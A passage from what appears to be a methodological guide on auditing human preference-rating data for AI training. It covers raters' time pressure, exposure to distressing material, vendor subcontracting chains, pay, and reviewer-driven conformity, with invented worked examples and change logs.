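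A fast rater may be good at the job. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared 60 pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept one very fast rater, a professional reader, after checking that leaving that person out did not distort the overall results. A fast rater may also be using AI. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which relays reporting by 404 Media, reviewers treat an unusually fast turnaround as one sign that a contractor has used AI to do the rating. In that case, the time does not reflect the rater's reading speed or tiredness.

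### What raters read before they choose

One study, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), recorded how raters read while making preference judgments. The team took 1,000 prompts with paired responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset and blurred all the text. Raters had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them, and the software recorded where the mouse went and how long it stayed there. The team recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific and gave each ten comparisons in random order, so that three people judged every pair.

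In 54% of comparisons, raters went back to something they had already read. In 38.4% of cases they returned to the response they eventually chose, and in 25.4% to the one they rejected, which is consistent with a last check before submitting. They also tended to skip the ends of responses, particularly rejected ones. In the earlier example of the grieving user, Response B's suggestion to see a doctor comes at the end, so a rater who stops early would miss it.

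Overall agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often. Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, a difference of about six seconds over two responses of average length.

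Total time on task therefore includes both time spent checking a choice, which is associated with agreement, and time spent wavering between two choices, which is associated with disagreement. This might help explain why seconds per label was uninformative in the Setswana project.

The links with agreement don't establish what causes it. Two responses of similar quality could make people hesitate, read slowly and disagree, even if nothing about the raters had changed. The statistical tests also appear to treat each pair of raters as independent evidence, although the same person appears in many pairs, so the results are probably less certain than the published significance levels suggest. Ten comparisons are also far less work than a shift. De Langis and colleagues did not set out to study fatigue, and their blurred screen made reading slower and less natural.

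Mouse-tracked reading measures would still be useful over a full working day. An auditor with scroll logs, a rough substitute, could check whether raters reach the ends of long responses less often in hour eight than in hour one. If they do, and their choices change too, incomplete reading is a plausible cause to investigate.

### Time limits and output targets

The time limit should be recorded with each label because it can change during a project. In 2026, the Turkish news outlet bianet interviewed a freelance communications expert, identified as Victoria, whom a talent broker had hired for a leading AI laboratory's project. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed per task, and tasks that ran over went unpaid. The project's workforce tripled at the same time. If the labels from that project changed afterwards, either the new limit or the new raters could be responsible.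 The article describes AI training and evaluation in general and does not say whether Victoria ranked pairs of responses.

Time limits also affect who labels what. In the blog post *digital boss*, Salomons (2026), a former AI trainer, describes tasks that timed out and went to someone else if he took too long. His work included reviewing generated output, though he does not mention ranking. In preference work, the same arrangement would move long comparisons from slower raters to faster ones. A file of submitted labels would not show these reassignments, so the auditor also needs records of assignments that never led to a submission.

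Handshake caps the paid time for each task based on the average time similar tasks take. If the cap is near the average, even careful raters will exceed it on some tasks. Raters can edit their own times, so recorded durations may cluster just below the cap. The auditor can check for this and compare the edited times with the platform's timestamps.

Workers often say they get too little time per task. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that more than half of those given an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. The survey recruited through social media and worker networks, and its respondents did many kinds of data work. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relayed a 2023 Bloomberg report that people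 sometimes had as little as three minutes to assess answers from Google's Bard chatbot. It is unclear whether they compared answers in pairs.

Output targets work differently because raters can decide where to save time. In its consultations on data work, the German development agency GIZ (2026) heard about requirements for both volume and accuracy. Suppose a rater must finish 80 comparisons in eight hours, an average of six minutes each. If she has finished 60 with an hour left, she has an average of three minutes for each of the rest. The auditor can calculate this average for every label from the target, the time left in the shift and the number already submitted. It may be a better indicator of haste than the target alone, which is the same all day.

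### Hours missing from the records

Even complete logs from one platform cover only part of many raters' work. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 37% of respondents had one additional job and 18% had two or more. According to UCLA Anderson Review, researchers who sought out people working on several AI platforms heard the names of 20 other platforms. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in India who compared answers for the platform Outlier for about five hours a day over three days. Outlier's records could show those roughly 15 hours but not any other work he did that week.

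Payroll records also omit unpaid waiting. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South who averaged 22.7 hours a week, of which 7.8 were unpaid. Two-thirds of the American survey's respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks. Victoria's billed time fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks, but she also spent unbilled time refreshing the page in case a task appeared.

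If unrecorded hours are unrelated to recorded ones, they make an effect of workload harder to detect but do not bias the estimate in a simple linear analysis. The problem is worse if raters with little work on one platform make up the hours elsewhere. The people with the shortest recorded weeks might then be the most tired, and the estimated effect could even have the wrong sign.

At the start of a session, an auditor can ask raters how many hours they have worked in the last day and week across all jobs, including time spent waiting. The answers will be rough. *TurkScanner* (2019), which collected 9,155 task records from 84 Mechanical Turk workers, found working time hard to record accurately, whether by software or by asking people. The auditor should store reported and logged hours in separate fields so that readers can see any large gap between them.

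## Recording exposure to sensitive material

Two raters may each have worked six hours, one on recipes and the other on messages from people considering suicide. To distinguish their exposure, an auditor needs a record of what each rater saw and a rule for turning that record into a number for each label.

### Grading topic and severity

Material that a safety team would not flag can still upset a rater. A filter for harmful content would catch a request for bomb-making instructions but let through the earlier prompt about a father's death, which might affect a rater more. The auditor should therefore record a prompt's topic separately from its severity. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose four groups of prompts for testing chatbots: grief, abuse and traumatic loss; loneliness and broken attachments; neutral requests for information; and borderline cases between emotional support and refusal.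 An auditor could sort raters' prompts in the same way and add groups for sexual, violent and hateful material.

A simple severity scale might run from 0 (nothing disturbing) through 1 (a painful subject mentioned) and 2 (a sustained or personal account) to 3 (graphic detail). The grade should cover everything on the screen, because a calm question can get a graphic answer. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI's contractors rate replies to real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes reading a whole conversation and a summary of the user's earlier chats. Grading only the last message would miss much of what they read. One workable rule is to give each comparison the grade of its worst element and also store the separate grades.

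Raters could grade the severity of the material themselves, since they have already read it, but their standards may shift with exposure. If people get used to insults, the most exposed raters will grade the same insult lowest, and the measure will understate their exposure. Ordinary internet users could also grade the material. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* reports an international survey of how severe they consider different kinds of harmful content. The respondents' views do not depend on what a particular rater saw that week, but they may not match the effect of reading such material all day.

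A language model can grade millions of items cheaply without exposing anyone to them, although it may have learned its standards from other raters. A reasonable compromise is to have a model apply the written scale to every item and two people from outside the project check a sample. Neither the model nor the two checkers should see the preference labels. The raters' own reports of what upset them belong in a separate field.

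### From grades to an exposure score

Suppose a rater saw an item of severity 3 two hours ago and one of severity 2 an hour ago, and is now looking at one of severity 1. A plain count gives 3 and a severity-weighted total gives 6. If the auditor thinks the effect of an item fades, she can give it a half-life of one hour, so that it counts for half as much after one hour and a quarter as much after two. The score is then 3 × ¼ + 2 × ½ + 1 = 0.75 + 1 + 1 = 2.75. In general:

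E(t) = Σ sᵢ × 2^(−(t − tᵢ)/h)

Here sᵢ is the severity of item i, tᵢ is when the rater saw it, t is the present and h is the half-life. The choice of measure can change which rater looks most exposed, as three invented histories show:

| What the rater saw | Count | Severity total | Minutes | One-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 two hours ago, 2 an hour ago, 1 now, for two minutes each | 3 | 6 | 6 | 2.75 |
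| Six items of severity 1, one a minute, the last just finished | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.8 |
| One item of severity 3, just finished after nine minutes | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

A count gives the same weight to a passing mention of death and a graphic description of one. A weighted total counts severity 3 as three times as bad as severity 1, which nobody has shown to be true, so the auditor should also keep separate counts for each grade. Minutes depend partly on the rater, because if upset raters read more slowly, the time they spend reflects their distress as well as their exposure.

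The score's half-life determines how long-lasting an effect the audit can detect. With a half-life of one hour, a 16-hour break reduces the score to 1/65,536 of its value, so the audit assumes that every rater starts the morning fresh and cannot detect strain that builds up over weeks. With a half-life of one week, about 94% of the score would remain after the same break. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's prediction that raters will come to favour validating answers concerns cumulative exposure, which doesn't fade. The drawback of a cumulative total is that it also rises with a rater's experience.

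The severity of the current item needs its own variable, separate from prior exposure. The subject of a prompt about abuse may affect which response people choose, even if it is the first such prompt they have seen. In the worked example, the auditor would record a prior exposure of 1.75 and a current severity of 1.

Where the data are too thin for any of this, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using the share of sensitive prompts among a rater's recent prompts, or in the whole batch over some period. Twelve sensitive prompts in the last 40 would give 30%, but so would three in the last ten, which is only a quarter as many sensitive prompts.

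The auditor must fix the formula before examining the labels, because trying many formulas raises the chance of a false positive. Four ways of grouping topics and five half-lives make 20 versions. If exposure had no effect and the versions were independent, at least one would pass the usual 5% significance threshold about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real versions overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set a similar rule for their pilot study of chatbot answers, requiring researchers to specify the statistical models and planned comparisons before collecting data. An auditor can do the same by dating and filing one main formula, then reporting the others as checks.

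### Carryover and direct exposure

Disturbing material could affect preference labels through two pathways, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish because they leave different traces. In the carryover pathway, a rater does safety labelling (marking content as harmful or against policy) and is still affected by it when she moves on to ranking answers. In the direct pathway, the ranking work itself contains prompts about self-harm, abuse, violence or crisis.

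| | Carryover | Direct exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Records needed | Assignment history across all projects and clients, with dates and hours | Order, time, topic and severity of every item in the ranking work |
| Pattern to look for | Lagged effects, such as Monday's safety labelling predicting Tuesday's choices | Drift within a session, and changing choices as distressing prompts accumulate |
| What a preference dataset alone would show | A shift with no visible source | Most of the pattern, if it has rater IDs and timestamps |

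Carryover is harder to study because the safety labelling may belong to another client, who has no reason to share it. An auditor who can't get the items can ask the vendor for the type of project and the hours each rater spent on it. Public sources don't report how many safety labellers also rank answers or how vendors move them between tasks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the evidence does not show that carryover happens.

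Some contractors who provide preference data see sensitive material directly. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on contractors who review image edits by Microsoft's Copilot. According to the internal instructions summarised in Digital Trends' *Copilot photo uploads can reach human reviewers, and faces reportedly aren’t blurred*, each contractor sees a user's original photo, the request and two edited versions, and chooses the better one. The requests included shortening women's skirts and putting people in sexually suggestive positions. The A.V. Club's *Microsoft contracts humans to review Copilot’s creepiest images* reports that there were at least hundreds of reviewers, and that their job was to judge how well the system had followed the request, not to moderate the images.

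The Copilot reviewers were doing pairwise preference work on images. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot prompt reviewers report being flooded with explicit images* says that Microsoft told contractors to rely on their gut reaction. Mood might influence a gut reaction more than a judgment against a detailed rubric, so the auditor should keep the instructions with the exposure records. The reporting does not establish how often explicit images came up, and nobody has tested whether they changed reviewers' later choices.

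Raters can be exposed to sensitive material without producing a label. Cox reports that OpenAI tells contractors in its guide to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns". A rater who escalates a conversation has still read it, but the conversation may never enter the preference dataset. The exposure record must therefore include escalated, skipped and timed-out tasks. It should also show whether the rater wrote the disturbing prompt or only read it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that red-teamers, who deliberately provoke models into harmful output, face distinct risks because they role-play and help create the material.

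### Warnings, unexpected material and support

A rater who expects a violent scene may react differently from one who comes across it unexpectedly while rating recipes. One Copilot contractor asked for an unsafe-content flag after receiving a set of upskirt photos. The auditor should record whether the project gave a warning, what it covered, and whether the rater saw it when joining the project, before opening the item, or not at all.

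The fullest accounts of unexpected material concern Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. A doctoral student told the Guardian in 2026 that workers on one project had been promised no nudity or gore. The student said they then received an audio transcript from pornography and clips of people vomiting, and also described police calls about violent events and a diagram of a baby's genitals to label. A company source replied that Scale AI shuts down tasks if someone flags inappropriate content, and that workers can stop any task that makes them uncomfortable. According to in.gr's *Κατάσκοποι στις ζωές των άλλων* (2026), a Greek account of the same investigation, which drew on ten workers, the source also said that Scale AI does not handle pornographic material, which conflicts with the student's account.

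The rest of the reply is compatible with the student's account. A worker who can stop at any time has usually seen the item before deciding to. With logs of when each item opened and when the worker skipped or flagged it, auditors could tell how much the right to refuse protected her. Outlier may hold even better evidence. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports a finding by the research collective DiPLab that the platform's tracking file could be rebuilt into a video of an entire work session.

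*AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit* (Morgante, 2025) reports a class action filed in California on 17 January 2025 against Scale AI, Outlier and a related company. According to Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content*, six plaintiffs described daily work on distressing scenarios and alleged that they got no warning and never received the counselling they were promised. A spokesperson answered that some safety projects involve sensitive content but that the company does not take on projects that may include child sexual abuse material. *Scale AI under fire in suit filed by former worker*, which covers another case, reports that the company's head of communications listed its safeguards as advance notice, the right to opt out at any time, and wellness programmes.

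None of these accounts describes preference ranking, but the Indian worker's case showed that Outlier also commissions comparisons of chatbot answers. The same people could be doing both kinds of task, and the platform's assignment history would show whether they are.

Since the two sides disagree about what workers received, the audit needs separate fields for support promised, support available during paid hours and support used. The type of support also matters. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which moderators with at least two years' experience reported more stress after looking at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks. It also cites studies in which blurring and filters reduced negative feelings. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content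 moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) examines that kind of protection. An auditor should note whether a rater saw an image blurred or in full.

The record should also include limits on exposure. Annotators for *STEMTOX* (2025), a dataset of toxic memes, received only 50 samples a day and had a daily 15-minute well-being session. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends daily limits, opt-outs and spreading difficult tasks across a team. These measures protect annotators but leave the auditor less variation to study. If everyone sees 50 disturbing items a day, daily exposure cannot explain why their choices differ.

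### How opt-outs and resignations distort comparisons

Suppose 100 raters normally choose the condolence-first answer 69% of the time. After heavy exposure, 30 of them would choose it 80% of the time and the other 70 would not change. If everyone keeps working, the average rises to 72.3%, an effect of 3.3 percentage points. If 20 of the 30 sensitive raters opt out of distressing prompts, the remaining 80 average 70.4%, and the apparent effect falls to 1.4 points because most of the raters whose judgment would have changed have left the comparison.

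Opting out can also push the material onto others, perhaps those least able to refuse. Managers may also shift it onto certain workers through how they assign tasks. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming, a participant described managers replacing men with women until women did all the testing for AI pornography. Comparing high and low exposure in that team would largely mean comparing women with men. The auditor should therefore ask who declined the work, and who assigned it and why.

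Savio and colleagues' data show how departures can hide a change. They followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, but only 131 had a third survey, taken 11 to 16 months into the job. The others may have left, started too late or chosen not to answer. On a scale of secondary traumatic stress (distress from other people's trauma) from 10 to 50, the average for those 131 rose by about one point, from 20.19 to 21.16. Comparing their final average with the starting average for all 311, which was 21.10, hides this rise because the 180 without a third survey had started higher, at about 21.8.

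The researchers avoided this problem by comparing each person's scores over time, and found a one-point rise that was not statistically significant. They could not find out how the other 180 people would have scored. An audit of preference labels should likewise follow individual raters and keep the last known exposure of everyone who leaves.

### Distress among moderators and safety labellers

The best recent survey, Spence and DeMarco's *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025), covered 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company, a much higher response rate than open online surveys get. On the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of psychological distress scored from 0 to 40, 24.4% were in the moderate-to-severe range. A third scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression. In an earlier anonymous online survey, these figures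 were 34.6% and 47.6%. Distressed people may have been more likely to answer the earlier survey, although the two groups also differed in age and region.

Moderators who said they saw distressing content daily scored 4.7 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it less than monthly. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect, but weekly or monthly exposure made almost no difference, so it looks more like a threshold at daily exposure. The question also asked about content that moderators found distressing. People who are already struggling may find more content distressing, which would produce the same correlation even if exposure weren't causing the higher scores.

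Savio and colleagues found less harm. Average secondary traumatic stress stayed in the low range of the ProQOL, a standard questionnaire for people in helping jobs, while burnout rose slightly but significantly. All the researchers worked for TaskUs, which screens applicants psychologically and gave these moderators paid time for a resilience programme. The study had no comparison group without the programme.

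| Source | Sample | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 moderators at one company | CORE-10 | 24.4% with moderate-to-severe distress |
| Spence and DeMarco | The same 160 | Short Warwick–Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale | 28.8% with low wellbeing |
| Savio and colleagues | 311 moderators at TaskUs, 131 by the third survey | ProQOL | No significant rise in secondary traumatic stress; small rise in burnout |

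Expansión's *Lo que pides a la IA no es privado* (2026) cites another study, from 2025, in which about 26% of moderators in several countries met the threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder. The article doesn't give the sample size or the questionnaire used, so the figure is hard to compare with the others.

For people who label harmful text to train AI, there are interviews and legal complaints but hardly any measurements of this kind. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes the risks of disturbing task content as underexplored, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) finds little research on red-teamers' mental health or on how the risk varies with severity. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that only 23% of the American data workers they surveyed had health insurance from their employer, which is some evidence about access to care but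 doesn't measure how many workers needed it.

The surveys of moderators cannot establish the rate of distress among preference rankers. Moderators often decide within 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times a shift, and a third of Spence and DeMarco's sample had seen child sexual abuse material. A person comparing chatbot answers may spend several minutes on each pair and see nothing more upsetting than rudeness all week, or may work on a crisis-support project and see mostly distressing material. The surveys also measured only how moderators felt, so they provide no data on how moderators judged.

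An auditor could close part of this gap by giving preference rankers the CORE-10 before they join a sensitive project and again at fixed intervals, and by keeping their answers from the vendor. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who worried about confidentiality were also more distressed, so the most distressed rankers may be especially reluctant to answer.

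## Recording vendors, contracts, pay and supervision

Companies that a rater never deals with often decide her hours, targets and prompts. The developer sets the number of labels and the deadline, and a vendor turns these into quotas and pay. To test whether these decisions changed the labels, an auditor needs to know which companies stood between the developer and each rater, what terms each set, and when those terms changed.

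### Mapping the chain

AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe one subcontracting chain in the United States. Google buys rating work from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to confidential union records. These firms often hire people as temps without paid holidays, or as contractors with neither paid holidays nor sick pay. Two people rating the same Google product may therefore have different employers, and a rater without sick pay is more likely to work while ill.

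An auditor can trace the chain of companies between the developer and the rater from both ends. The developer's purchase orders show the vendor, and the vendor's contracts show any subcontractors. The rater's payslip shows her legal employer, and her login page usually shows the platform. If these records don't link up, a company is missing from the auditor's list.

Raters can't provide a complete record of vendors and clients. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* mentions Kenyan workers on the platform Remotasks who did not know that Scale AI owned it. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes how platforms advertise projects under nicknames, without naming the client, to workers who must often sign non-disclosure agreements. Arends reports that some contracts also pass through foreign subsidiaries or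 shell companies.

The platform needs its own entry because any company in the chain may own it. Microsoft has long run a crowdsourcing platform, UHRS, that connects to the vendors Appen, Clickworker and OneForma, according to Silva in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a March 2026 report from the Dutch research organisation SOMO. A rater working on UHRS could therefore be employed by any of the three vendors.

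The rater's legal employer may have little control over working conditions. GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026) describes a mismatch between where companies extract value from data work and where legal accountability for working conditions lies. For each rule, the auditor should record who employs the rater and who made the rule. For example, if the developer sets the time allowed per task, the staffing firm may be unable to explain why that time changed.

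The finished map is a list of dated rows. One row might show that rater 0417 worked in Texas from 2 February to 12 April for a particular staffing firm, under a particular vendor, on the developer's platform. The auditor can then match every label to the arrangement the rater was working under when they submitted it.

### What to record at each link

| Item | Where to look | How it could change labels |
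|---|---|---|
| Legal employer | Payslip, employment contract | Raters without sick pay may work while ill |
| Site and region | Vendor's site list | Raters in one office share managers and advice about the task |
| Contract type | Contract | Raters who are easy to dismiss may hesitate to skip items or dispute corrections |
| Pay basis | Payroll, project terms | Pay per task rewards speed |
| Training | Course records, test results | Untrained raters may rely on easy cues such as length |
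| Rubric version received | Log of when each rater opened it | Raters may apply different standards at the same time |
| Quality checks | Quality manual, reviewers' decisions | Raters may choose what they expect the reviewer to choose |
| Grounds for rejection or removal | Terms of work, suspension records | Raters may avoid unusual choices, and removals change who is left |
| Monitoring | List of tracking programs and their settings | Raters may avoid long pauses for thought |

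Every row also needs the date of each change. The last column mostly contains hypotheses that nobody appears to have tested on preference rankings.

Pay per task rewards raters for working faster. A rater who earns $1 per comparison and spends four minutes on each makes $15 an hour. If she skips the ends of the responses and finishes in three minutes, she makes $20. Crowdwork platforms typically pay only for work the client approves, Silva writes, so the rater also gains by choosing whatever the client is likely to approve.

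Piece rates can also lead raters to let a chatbot judge for them. Dias found that Brazilian workers checking facts in posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen often asked ChatGPT because they earned about ten cents a post and had to get through 40 an hour. If many raters consult the same chatbot, their labels will share its mistakes.

Andrew Lauzon, who rates Google's models for GlobalLogic, said in an interview cited by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something. If Gemini gets a fact wrong, a second rater following the same instruction will probably confirm the error.

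Training and rubrics may matter more than the rate of pay. In an experiment reported in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), annotators given clear rules were right 85.6% of the time, against 76.8% with incomplete rules and 74.9% with broader standards. Paying for accuracy made much less difference (80.1% against 78.2%). This fits the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, which found no meaningful effect from bonuses. The annotation task had correct answers, so its results may not carry over to the many preference comparisons that have none.

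Revising a rubric can also change who judges which answers. Google used to encourage its raters to skip answers they lacked the expertise to assess. In late 2024 it told them to rate the parts they understood, according to a TechCrunch report that AWU-CWA and TechEquity cite. Labels on medical answers could have changed at that point because less knowledgeable people had begun to supply them. The date on the rubric may not be precise enough to detect this. One fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions in quick succession, so the auditor needs to know when each rater opened each version.

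Some agreements limit what the auditor can collect. In 2024, Google Help workers at Accenture won a contract that prohibits keystroke and mouse monitoring. An audit under similar terms could not collect the idle times and scroll logs discussed earlier.

### Quality checks and agreement

Vendors commonly have senior staff review the raters' work. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), an interview study of annotation companies, describes three rounds: a quality analyst checks the labels, a senior analyst rechecks a random sample, and a project manager checks again before delivery. After these checks, accuracy was usually around 98%. Preference labels often have no answer key, so for them such a figure may mean only that the reviewers agree with the labels after correcting them.

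Reviews can also affect a rater's job. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes managers who scored annotators from 1 to 4 on productivity, accuracy and "goodwill", which included being flexible about the demands of the work. A rater who disputes a correction might lose points for both accuracy and goodwill. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer who lacked his business expertise had marked his work down. He also said managers often told people to raise their average by doing more good work instead of appealing.

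*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) argues that instructions and accuracy measures let clients impose their view of the world on a dataset. A client may reasonably want this, since it is paying people to apply its rubric. But when the rubric doesn't cover a case, raters may learn to follow the reviewer's personal taste instead.

Agreement can then rise without any improvement in judgment. Suppose each rater independently picks the better response 70% of the time, and the reviewer does no better. The vendor starts suspending raters who often disagree with the reviewer. Each rater now guesses the reviewer's answer, always correctly, and submits it on a random half of their comparisons, with a different half for each rater. They use their own judgment on the rest.

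| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One rater picks the better response | 70% | 70% |
| Two raters agree | 58% | 68.5% |
| The majority of three raters picks the better response | 78.4% | 74.2% |

The vendor's agreement figures look better, but the majority vote is less accurate because several labels now repeat the reviewer's mistakes. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the same rule would raise each rater's accuracy to 80% and the majority's to about 87%. The auditor therefore needs independent evidence of how accurate the reviewers are. She also needs each rater's original label, any correction to it, and the name or code of the reviewer who made the correction.

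Evenly matched pairs are a good place to look for conformity among raters. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) points out that crowdsourcing projects typically treat agreement as quality even though some items are ambiguous. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) cites earlier work in which neither better guidelines nor quality control simply resolved ambiguous cases. If agreement on evenly matched pairs jumps the week after a vendor introduces a penalty, the auditor should suspect that raters are guessing which answer the reviewer will prefer.

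### A sample change log

The following log covers an invented project with two vendors, where raters judge answers to people in distress.

| In force from (2026) | Change | Raters affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 08:00 UTC | Developer replaces rubric 3.1 with 3.2, which asks for an acknowledgement of the user's feelings | All 240, as each opens the new version | Both rubrics, opening log |
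| 11 March, 06:00 UTC | Vendor 1 replaces hourly pay with pay per comparison | 60 raters in Nairobi | Pay notice, payroll |
| 30 March, 06:00 UTC | Vendor 1 begins suspending raters who agree with reviewers less than 90% of the time | All 120 at Vendor 1 | Quality manual, suspension records |
| 13 April, 14:00 UTC | Vendor 2 moves raters to a staffing firm, which gives them new IDs | 40 raters in Texas | Contracts, table matching old and new IDs |
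| 4 May, 08:00 UTC | Developer moves half of Vendor 1's work to Vendor 2 | All raters at both vendors | Purchase orders, task-routing log |

If condolence-first answers start winning more often at both vendors as raters open rubric 3.2, the rubric is the most likely cause. A rise at Vendor 1 alone after 30 March, with higher agreement, would suggest that the suspension rule was responsible. Without the table of IDs, an analyst would think that 40 experienced Texas raters had left and 40 beginners had arrived. The last entry records a change in each vendor's share of the labels, which may shift the overall share of condolence-first wins in May even if no rater changes her mind.

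The first column should give the date a change took effect, with the announcement date stored separately. News reports usually give only the announcement date. Google said in 2024 that it was ending its contract with Appen, whose workers had helped train the model now called Gemini, and moving the work to new suppliers. An analyst would need the dates of Appen's last label and each new supplier's first label, and Appen's work may overlap with theirs.

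The log should also include events that could frighten raters. Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies on 16 April 2026 after Meta gave notice that it was ending their engagement in Nairobi. Grace, the data worker Arends interviewed, said that after the February exposé about Meta's glasses, people at work searched for the leaker and threatened to "deal with" them. Labels from those weeks could differ from earlier ones even if pay, hours and rubric stayed the same. Meta and Sama did not respond to Arends's request for comment.

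### What outsiders know about the suppliers

Silva's map for SOMO is the broadest recent attempt to identify the suppliers. It links Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia to at least 30 companies that provide data work. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, but many recruit worldwide, so the location of a supplier's headquarters is a poor guide to where its raters work. Silva used only public sources and says the map is probably incomplete. It also covers all kinds of data work, so a link between two companies doesn't show that one sold the other preference labels.

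Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues worked with members of the African Content Moderators Union and traced 17 firms across 43 African countries (*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, 2025). An auditor could use such maps to check a vendor's list of sites for gaps.

The SOMO report also helps explain why vendors pass pressure on to raters. A single client sometimes provides 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, while large developers spread their work over several vendors. Google accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract, a year after American raters on the project won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency. In June 2025 Meta announced it would buy 49% of Scale AI, after which Google and other clients reportedly left. A month later Scale AI announced it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale AI told SOMO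 that no evidence linked Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities.

Competition for contracts can put pressure on raters to work faster. A worker at Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's staffing firms, recalled a manager telling raters to speed up or lose their jobs, because the firm had not yet secured the project. Labels from a trial period may therefore come from people working unusually fast, so the auditor should record whether the contract was still in doubt when the labels were collected.

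Silva contacted seven companies and quotes replies from three. Amazon referred to its Supply Chain Standards, which require suppliers to keep working conditions safe and treat workers with respect. Appen said it had introduced rates at least equivalent to local minimum wages and offered wellness services on sensitive projects. Scale AI said its Remotasks contributors choose when and how much they work, and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum. Fairwork, a research project, scored all four of the mapped vendors it had assessed below five out of ten. Scale AI called Fairwork's ratings "overly subjective in key areas". An auditor with payroll records and logged hours could check the claims about minimum pay.

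### What American data workers report

The survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity covers contracts and supervision in more detail. It ran between April and July 2025, after members of the Alphabet Workers Union had tested the questionnaire. The organisers also interviewed 15 of the 160 respondents.

| Subject | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Pay | Median of $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week |
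| Pay by contract | Median of $14.60 for part-time employees, $21 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors |
| Unpaid preparation | 26% got no pay for training and 53% none for qualification tests |
| Quality of training | 15% found it highly effective, 49% moderately effective and 36% not effective |
| Tasks without adequate training | 46% got them several times a week or more, and another 37% at least once a month |
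| Time pressure | More than 60% had skipped or escalated tasks because the estimated time was too short, and 33% did so often every week |
| Evaluation | 14% found the criteria completely clear, 50% somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear |
| Suspension | 31% had experienced it, and 88% of those got no pay while it lasted |
| Sensitive content | 70% had to consider a consent form, and 11% said refusing to sign would cost them their job |

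Unclear criteria could weaken the conformity in the earlier example, because raters who don't know what the reviewer wants can't reliably copy her choices. Raters might also pick whichever response seems easiest to defend, such as the longer one. The survey did not examine labels, so it can't show which of these effects occurs.

The people who answered may not be typical. A union that campaigns for these workers helped run the survey, and dissatisfied workers were probably more likely to see it and reply. If people who found the criteria unclear were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the 86% in the sample would correspond to about 67% of the workforce. The true difference in response rates is unknown. Many respondents worked for Google's suppliers. A few held jobs close to preference ranking, including Kirn Gill II, who compares two sets of Google search results side by side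 for the vendor Telus.

The report's summaries also need careful reading. It says 87% regularly get tasks they are not adequately trained for, but this includes people who said it happened about once a month. It also gives the share of independent contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another. An auditor can use the survey to decide what to ask a vendor, but shouldn't assume its percentages apply to the raters on a particular project.

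### Developers' standards for raters

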